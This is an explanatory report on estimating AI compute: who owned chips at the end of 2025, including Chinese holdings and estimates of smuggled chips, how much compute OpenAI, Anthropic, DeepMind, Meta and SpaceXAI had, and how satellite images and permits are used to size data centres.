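Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which company A bought 20% and company B bought 16%. A then has between 1.6 and 2.4 million chips, and B has between 1.3 and 1.9 million. The intervals overlap, but A has more whatever the total is, because both percentages apply to the same total.

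Epoch AI makes this point about its own intervals, and it holds as long as the main uncertainty is common to both companies. It doesn't help compare Amazon's and Google's Nvidia holdings, because each company's share is uncertain and the central estimates are equal. It also helps less in comparing Google's TPUs with Microsoft's Nvidia chips, because the two estimates come from different sellers' accounts and can be wrong in different directions.

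### CoreWeave as a test case

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is the best-documented owner. It is a listed company, almost all of its business is AI compute, and it publishes its power capacity. The filing for its stock market listing gave 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. From the difference, Epoch AI calculates how much power each new chip needed:

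(360 − 70) megawatts ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) GPUs = 1,472 watts per added GPU

Nearly all the new chips must have been H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave did not deploy Blackwell chips until 2025. An H100's server power is 1,275 watts, which comes to 1,454 watts after multiplying by the usual 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. The close match suggests that CoreWeave's megawatt figures refer to IT power.

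In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that each B200 uses 2,080 watts and each B300 uses 2,258. On these assumptions, the extra 490 megawatts would power about 247,000 GPUs, or about 532,000 H100e. Adding about 249,000 older chips brings the total in working data centres at the end of 2025 to 781,000 H100e (90% interval 758,000–805,000).

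That interval extends only 3% either way, which seems too narrow. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the delay before installation and the power each chip needs, but not how far CoreWeave's mix of purchases differed from the average customer's. The effect could be large, since 490 megawatts would support 333,000 H100e if every new chip were an H100 and nearly 600,000 if every one were a B200. The first case is very unlikely because CoreWeave was offering Blackwell systems by February 2025, but even a modest change in the mix would move the estimate outside the interval.

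Epoch AI also checks the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes rents of $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell chip, with customers renting the chips 80% of the time. The fleet should then have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

This is reassuring about the fleet as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the newest chips. The 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave already had in January would alone have earned about $3.5 billion at those rents (250,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 80%). More than half of the year's new power arrived in the fourth quarter, and the chips using it would have earned only around $0.3 billion before the year ended. CoreWeave could have had many more or many fewer of these chips without much effect on its revenue for the year.

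Another of Epoch AI's checks needs correcting. It multiplies Abilene's performance per megawatt by CoreWeave's 850 megawatts to get 734,000 H100e. But it uses 590 megawatts as Abilene's IT power, which is close to the site's facility power and well above the newer IT estimate of 412 megawatts. A better comparison would apply the H100's 690 H100e per megawatt to CoreWeave's first 360 megawatts and Abilene's 1,236 H100e per megawatt to the 490 megawatts added in 2025, which gives about 854,000 H100e. That should be somewhat too high because some of the chips CoreWeave added were Hoppers, so 781,000 remains a sensible estimate.

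### Who owned the compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI credits the five hyperscalers with 71% of the world's AI compute. Their share of Nvidia's chips alone was about 60%. The overall figure is higher because all the TPUs and Trainiums in the count belong to Google and Amazon.

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owned almost 4 million H100e in TPUs, with an interval of 3.1–4.5 million. TPUs made up around three quarters of its compute, so a ranking based only on Nvidia's customers would place Google far behind Microsoft. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. CoreWeave and xAI ranked below the hyperscalers, with 781,000 for CoreWeave and about 550,000 in xAI's two Colossus data centres.

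Epoch AI has published other percentages for the hyperscalers. Its newsletter gave "about two-thirds" when the ownership data first came out, probably because of an error described in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for that data. Until 15 April 2026, the data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which added about 1 million H100e to the world total. If the hyperscalers own 14.2 million H100e, correcting the total from 21 million to 20 million raises their share from 68% to 71%. Figures of about 60% refer either to early 2024 or to Nvidia's chips alone.

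The 71% figure is also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because that quarter's data was not final. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million H100e, and chips sold that year would make up roughly 60% of the stock by its end. Ownership of those chips could differ considerably from that of the current stock. The rapid growth of Nvidia's smaller customers would reduce the hyperscalers' share, while Google's growing TPU orders would raise it.

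### Chips that have been sold but are not yet running

Most of these estimates measure sales. Working capacity is smaller because of deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI calculates that if the lag is one quarter, about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025.

The lag probably varies between owners and over time. In Epoch AI's model, CoreWeave's lag falls from one quarter to about five weeks during 2025. Part of the reasoning is that GPUs cost $30,000–40,000 or more each, so a company adding capacity as fast as CoreWeave would tie up billions of dollars by buying a full quarter ahead. Hyperscalers have the same incentive, but they publish less about their installation times.

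If every owner had the same lag between buying chips and running them, the shares would change much less than the totals. But the figures for CoreWeave and xAI cover chips in working data centres, while those for hyperscalers cover chips sold. CoreWeave's 781,000 H100e are 3.9% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 but, if the lag was one quarter, 4.9% of the 16 million that were running. Comparisons with hyperscalers therefore slightly understate the relative size of CoreWeave and xAI.

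The count leaves out some hardware, such as the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which inflates the count. The effect is small while the stock is growing so fast, because chips old enough to retire are a small part of it.

### Joint owners and unnamed owners

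Joint ownership affected few chips through 2025, though Meta will share Hyperion, a data centre it is building, with outside investors.

Outside ownership matters more from 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of the TPU v7 for Anthropic, so analysts can no longer credit every TPU to Google. Broadcom's target for the year was 1 gigawatt, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e, slightly more than CoreWeave and xAI had combined at the end of 2025. The ranking of owners can therefore change depending on whether analysts count leased chips as Anthropic's or the investors'. CRN reported that Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone plan to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

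About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 has no named owner in Epoch AI's data. Dozens of neoclouds may hold most of it. Other owners include research laboratories, companies that buy chips for their own models, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. Nvidia also sells to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which provided 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Foreign governments support these projects, but companies usually own them, and many of the owners are probably neoclouds.

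"Other" is what remains after subtracting everyone else's chips, so errors in the other estimates carry over into it. The double-counted Oracle chips changed the world total by 5%, but they changed "Other" by a much larger percentage because all of them had been counted there. The data is therefore better evidence of how much the largest companies own than of how the rest is divided.

### Chinese holdings and smuggled chips

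Epoch AI estimates that mainland Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the four largest US hyperscalers. The estimate covers legally bought chips and chips made by Chinese firms. Nvidia's legal sales since 2022 account for about 400,000 H100e. Huawei's Ascend chips are now the larger source, at least by rated speed, but estimates of their number differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, though it may have meant only chips made entirely within China.

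Smuggled chips are the largest gap in the Chinese figure. US export controls prohibit selling the most advanced chips to China without a licence, but buyers there have obtained many through intermediaries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount in two ways.

One method estimates smuggling from alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain. US indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, worth some 282,000 H100e, went missing or were sent on to China in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up about 90% of this total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI reduces the total for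 allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then increases it for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators have found a quarter of all cases, with a range from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

The other method multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, this method gives about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

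The agreement between the methods is only somewhat reassuring, because some of the same chips and news reports appear in both. One method also depends on the detection rate and the other on the average vendor's sales, and nobody has measured either. CNAS (2025), a US think tank whose work Epoch AI drew on, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

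Trade records provide evidence of chip smuggling without relying on indictments or vendors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route.

Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share of world compute from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%. The top of the interval, 1.6 million H100e, is less than Meta owned but would raise China's share to about 13%. Neither amount would change the hyperscalers' 71% share much, because Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips came out of the "Other" group.

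Epoch AI published a separate estimate in October 2026, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. These figures describe where chips are, not who owns them, so the 72% can't be used to check the hyperscalers' 71%. The China figure also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, a practice US rules generally still allowed in early 2026.

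## Estimating how much computing power each AI developer uses

Estimates of who owns AI compute start from chip sellers' revenue, but nobody publishes a comparable record of who uses it. Cloud companies seldom reveal how many chips each customer rents. Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI laboratories use but don't report how many the laboratories get. Estimates of use therefore rest on a few disclosures, leaked documents and press reports. For Google and Meta, analysts must also guess the laboratories' share of the chips.

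Epoch AI has published estimates of the total compute that five developers each had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. A rented chip counts even when it is idle, so the figures measure capacity rather than calculations performed.

### OpenAI's power figures

OpenAI has reported a total capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into H100e requires knowing what kind of power OpenAI meant and which chips used it.

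Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI meant IT power at 90%. If OpenAI meant facility power, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The 2025 estimate could then fall to just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

As for the chips, OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia in 2025 and rented on long contracts, so chips that it added in one year were still in use the next. Its figures imply that it added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales outside China, after a delay for installation. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. A Hopper needs about 1,453 watts of IT power and counts as 1 H100e, while a Blackwell needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. The average for the two generations is therefore:

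(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

OpenAI's older, less efficient A100s bring the average for all its chips down to about 890 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI weights its simulation slightly towards OpenAI having understated its power, so the median is 1,950 megawatts instead of 1,900. Multiplying the average by the median power gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25–2.19 million.

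The interval also allows for uncertainty about how long chips take to install. If installation took longer, fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would be Blackwells. Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, but it matters for 2023, when "0.2 gigawatts" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical power roughly tripled each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

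### A check from cloud spending

OpenAI's spending provides a second estimate that doesn't use the power figures:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are annual totals, so an analyst has to estimate the year-end spending rates. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Using this method, Epoch AI arrives at a median estimate of 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

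The two methods differ by only 6% for the end of 2025 but by more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Some of the close match in 2025 is probably luck, although the intervals overlap in both years. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the relevant dates, while the spending method requires assumptions about both growth and prices.

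Nvidia's annual report offers weaker support. It mentions one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the more than 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

### Anthropic and the OpenAI memo

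The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity comes from its closest rival, OpenAI, which estimated in a leaked memo for investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its lead look large, so Epoch AI allows for a true figure from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* attributes the 1.4-gigawatt figure to Anthropic itself, which could lead a reader to think that both companies had reported it.

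Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia's sales mix can't be used to convert Anthropic's power into H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s accounted for 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the other chips averaged 977. The overall average is about 865, which gives 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The estimate depends less on the Trainium share than on the power. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

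A total above 1 million H100e is plausible for Anthropic. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 470,000 at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only major user. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000, which at least one industry analyst believes were for Anthropic. Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips.

Its reported spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but according to the memo it had 74% as much power as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of it. Its Trainiums and TPUs may cost less than Nvidia chips. They may also do less computation per watt, in which case Anthropic's power would overstate its computing power. The spending and power figures may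 also cover different things.

Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026, after Epoch AI had made its estimates, and its figures help to test these explanations. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025. Revenue was $4.6 billion, so the cost was about $7.4 billion, somewhat more than the press had reported.

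The quarterly results in Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, imply that Anthropic spent about $0.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the second. That leaves about $5 billion for the second half, so most of the spending did come late in the year. Spending then reached about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the turn of the year, Anthropic was therefore spending roughly $12 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's $24 billion. Late growth explains only part of the gap between 42% and 74%.

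Cheaper chips could explain most of the rest. If Epoch AI's central estimates are right, Anthropic was paying about $1.20 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. A developer that relies on Trainiums and TPUs could plausibly pay a quarter less. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU v7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar rated speed. The spending figures are therefore compatible with the memo, but they would also fit a smaller capacity at a higher price.

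### Google DeepMind and Meta

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the hard part is estimating each laboratory's share of its parent company's compute. Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% of them were installed and working, or about 3.4 million. It then estimates DeepMind's share:

DeepMind's share = (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud) + (share outside Cloud × DeepMind's part of that)

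Google says about half of its computing power goes to Cloud. DeepMind's share of that half runs Gemini for businesses, and its share of the other half is used for its research and Gemini for consumers. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind had 35% of Cloud's half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. That is 1.58 million H100 equivalents, with an interval of 1.01–2.55 million.

Nobody outside Google knows either percentage. Epoch AI reasons that Gemini for businesses probably needed less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic sold more AI to businesses and probably had less inference capacity than that. The accounting item "Alphabet-level activities", which mostly covers AI research, gives only a rough idea of DeepMind's compute because it also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion of research and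 development expenses.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, which implies that Cloud uses about half. DeepMind's training does not count as Cloud use, so only about 10% of Google's compute would remain for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else.

Uncertainty about DeepMind's share of Google's computing power widens the interval more than uncertainty about how many working chips Google has. Varying only the share, from 32% to 67%, gives DeepMind between 1.1 and 2.3 million H100e, compared with 1.2 to 2.1 million when only the number of working chips varies.

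Meta splits its chips mainly between Meta Superintelligence Labs and its recommender systems. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were working at the end of 2025, and that the lab used 52% of these. Adding about 90,000 rented H100e brings the lab's total to 996,000. The estimate for this total ranges from 606,000 to 1.64 million, mainly because the lab's share of Meta's own working chips could be anywhere from 33% to 81%.

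Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business and not to generative AI. Generative AI could still have received most of the AI spending, because capex also covers things unrelated to AI. Suppose that 70% of Meta's capex went on AI and 51% on the core business. The 30% unrelated to AI would count as core business, leaving 21% for recommender systems. That is 30% of the AI spending, so generative AI could have received the other 70%. Analysts' estimates are closer to an even split between the two, but some of them come from offhand remarks on a podcast.

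Meta's rented compute adds less uncertainty than the size of its contracts might suggest. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show that only two customers each provided more than a tenth of its revenue, and these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave no more than about $800 million a year, roughly a third of what its contract will eventually cost.

### Which rankings are secure

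SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because most of its compute was in the two Colossus data centres, and the company has disclosed many of their chip counts. The two data centres held 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips, which gives the 615,000 total in its launch announcement. The total in its documentation is 635,000 because Epoch AI allows for a one-in-three chance that part of another cluster was already running.

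| Developer | Estimate for end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
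| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | company statements about Colossus |

OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, even though their intervals overlap. The evidence for this is power, spending and the much larger amount of money OpenAI had raised. SpaceXAI had less compute than Anthropic and was probably fifth, though Meta's laboratory could have been lower. Meta's laboratory is unlikely to have been first, because all of Meta's working chips had about as much computing power as OpenAI's, and the laboratory would have needed nearly all of them. The data are not enough to determine whether OpenAI or DeepMind was first, or how DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's laboratory ranked relative to each other.

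The ranking of developers may have changed in 2026. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) draws on reporting by The Information to put Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, more than three times the memo's figure for 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic had closed much of the spending gap with OpenAI by the third quarter, when its compute bill was just under $10 billion.

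Spending has become a worse guide to capacity, however. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that $5.0 billion of that quarter's bill was for short-term compute, which costs Anthropic much more than its multi-year contracts do. Prices can vary widely. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had found a price of $3.30 per GPU-hour for a GB200 on long contracts. An analyst who applied the old price to the new spending would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of more than three.

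How much computing power SpaceXAI has depends on how much SpaceX rents out. SpaceX's data centres had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after Anthropic rented Colossus 1. Google's rental agreement covers roughly another 280,000.

### Models served through a partner's cloud

Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes the chips that run its models on partners' clouds, while the total for OpenAI leaves such chips out.

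Anthropic's sales through its cloud partners used only about 10% of its compute in 2025. It reportedly passed $360 million of revenue to these partners that year, from which Epoch AI infers that sales through them were about $1 billion, perhaps a quarter of the revenue from running its models. The share of compute was smaller because most of Anthropic's compute went to research. That share has probably grown since. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules.

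The compute that Microsoft used for OpenAI's models may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. Including it would raise OpenAI's total to as much as 2.2 million H100e. One argument for including it is that OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's products that used those models, but that arrangement ended in April 2026.

OpenAI leads Anthropic whether or not Microsoft's chips are included in OpenAI's total. The choice matters more in the comparison with DeepMind, because DeepMind's total already includes the computing power used to run Gemini models for businesses through Google Cloud. Including Microsoft's chips would therefore be more consistent, and it would make it more likely that OpenAI leads DeepMind.

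### Research and inference

Two developers with equal compute can devote very different amounts of it to research. OpenAI devoted half of its compute, around 900,000 H100e, to research and development in 2025. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) found that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 also went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If Anthropic devoted between half and two-thirds of its compute to research at the end of 2025, that share was 600,000 to 800,000 H100e. OpenAI's lead in research compute may therefore have been much smaller than its lead in total compute.

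Even research compute says little about the size of a developer's biggest training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the stock market. They estimated the cost of the final runs that produced each company's released models:

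cost = total operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates for the Chinese companies are based on the assumption that chips ran at 15–35% of their peak speed during the main phase of training and cost $1.50–3.00 an hour. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released.

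These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The estimates for the Chinese companies are also sensitive to individual models. Without its video models, whose training compute is uncertain, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%.

### The five developers' share of world compute

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If chips took one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38% of that total.

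With a delay of two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer delay would also mean Google and Meta had fewer working chips. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for both companies lowers the five developers' total to about 5.7 million, or 47%. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's working compute, though the margin could be small. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in May 2026, but calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

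It suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to uses such as recommendations, image generation, biology and robotics.

### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of working compute at the end of 2025, and their use was growing faster than the total. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled that year while the world's had tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if two developers started with 20% and both growth rates continued. Each year their share would be multiplied by 4/3:

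share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles to 40% in about 2.4 years and passes 80% in 4.8. It would exceed 100% after 5.6 years, so the faster growth has to end before then. This timing is sensitive to the growth rates. If the developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the first doubling would take 4.5 years.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. In an interview published in August 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he said that about a third of the compute coming into use that year was going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If 33 million H100e are added in 2026 to the 20 million already sold, and a third of the new chips go to the two companies, they will have about 26% of the total by the end of the year. This is close to the 27% that Epoch AI's formula gives for the first year of its illustration.

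The two forecasts differ more over what happens next. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies' share of the world's compute reaches 50% during 2029. For them to have most of it by the end of 2028, their share of the chips added in 2027 and 2028 would need to rise sharply from a third to about 54%, assuming yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold.

Patel expects this because he thinks the two companies can outbid everyone else. He puts the cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic's prospectus supports the general point. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than five times what it spent on compute to serve customers. But it also has to pay for research. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third,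 and Rijo reported that the expensive short-term compute was the largest cause.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI had raised its planned compute spending by more than 40% within a few months and expected to use up $278 billion of cash. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

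Some of that capacity may not arrive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or include rights to cancel. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this spending by the end of September 2027. Its agreements with SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice.

The companies that build the data centres also need money. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash their operations generate in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding at the same pace. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded from its study of Anthropic's financing that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first obstacle.

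Chip production sets a firmer limit. The two companies can grow faster than the industry only by taking chips that others would have used. Epoch AI believes their demand was the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. Once they use most of the supply, they can't keep growing much faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute each year would then require worldwide AI capex to more than double annually, even as computing gets cheaper. Patel expects capex to rise from just over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028, well short of that pace.

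## Measuring data centres from satellite images and permits

Sales figures and company accounts help to estimate how many chips a company has, but they seldom show where the chips are. Satellite images and permits help to estimate the computing power at individual data centres. Computing equipment turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the cooling machinery usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from this machinery, calculates how much compute that power could support, and checks the results against permits and company statements.

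### Finding a site

The search for a data centre usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or someone else's database. The New York Times, for example, first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and recognised the design from Amazon's site in Indiana. A search for one data centre can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

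Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show cleared land and roofs, but not cooling fans, because each pixel is ten metres wide. New images arrive about every three days, weather permitting. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organisation.

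Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form neat rows of boxes without fans alongside the building.
- In the United States, a substation looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

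FAS doubts that analysts can find data centres from satellite images alone, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. The Mississippi search doesn't contradict this, because it started from a news report and a familiar design.

Images can also give a rough idea of a site's power supply. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. The FAS report inferred that another substation could also supply 150 megawatts because it looked about the same size, and this agreed with the utility's plans. The inference relied on the utility's figure for the first substation, since the image alone would have given only the relative sizes.

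### What permits add

Data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number of generators and the power of each, and sometimes the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, and the generators' total capacity then indicates the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they need to run at full load.

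Permits describe what a company plans to build, and those plans can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. By May 2026 it was preparing part of the land for a new design with nine buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Documents for the original design would now give the wrong size for the finished campus.

A company may also install more than its permits allow. According to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. An estimate of the site's power based only on permits would have left out more than half of those turbines. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

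### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It found that a unit's cooling capacity is closely related to the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The model treats different types separately. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils of refrigerant, while a cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which carries away far more heat for the same airflow. Once the model has estimated the capacity of one unit, the calculation is:

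IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives the seven towers a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states that they can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, or 4,396 watts:

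144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit's figure is a nominal capacity, not a measurement of heat. The conversion assumes that the water cools by 10°F (about 5.6°C) in the tower, and the true capacity would be different if it cooled by more or less.

The model's almost perfect match on cooling capacity also does not validate the next step, which is estimating IT power from that capacity. If the building needed all 210.5 megawatts of cooling, its IT power should be at least 175 megawatts, using the usual peak PUE of 1.2 for a hyperscaler. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 megawatts, so estimating IT power from cooling capacity would overstate this building's IT power by more than a factor of two. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter-running equipment later.

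### From megawatts to chips

If the type of chip is known, rearranging the usual formula for IT power gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

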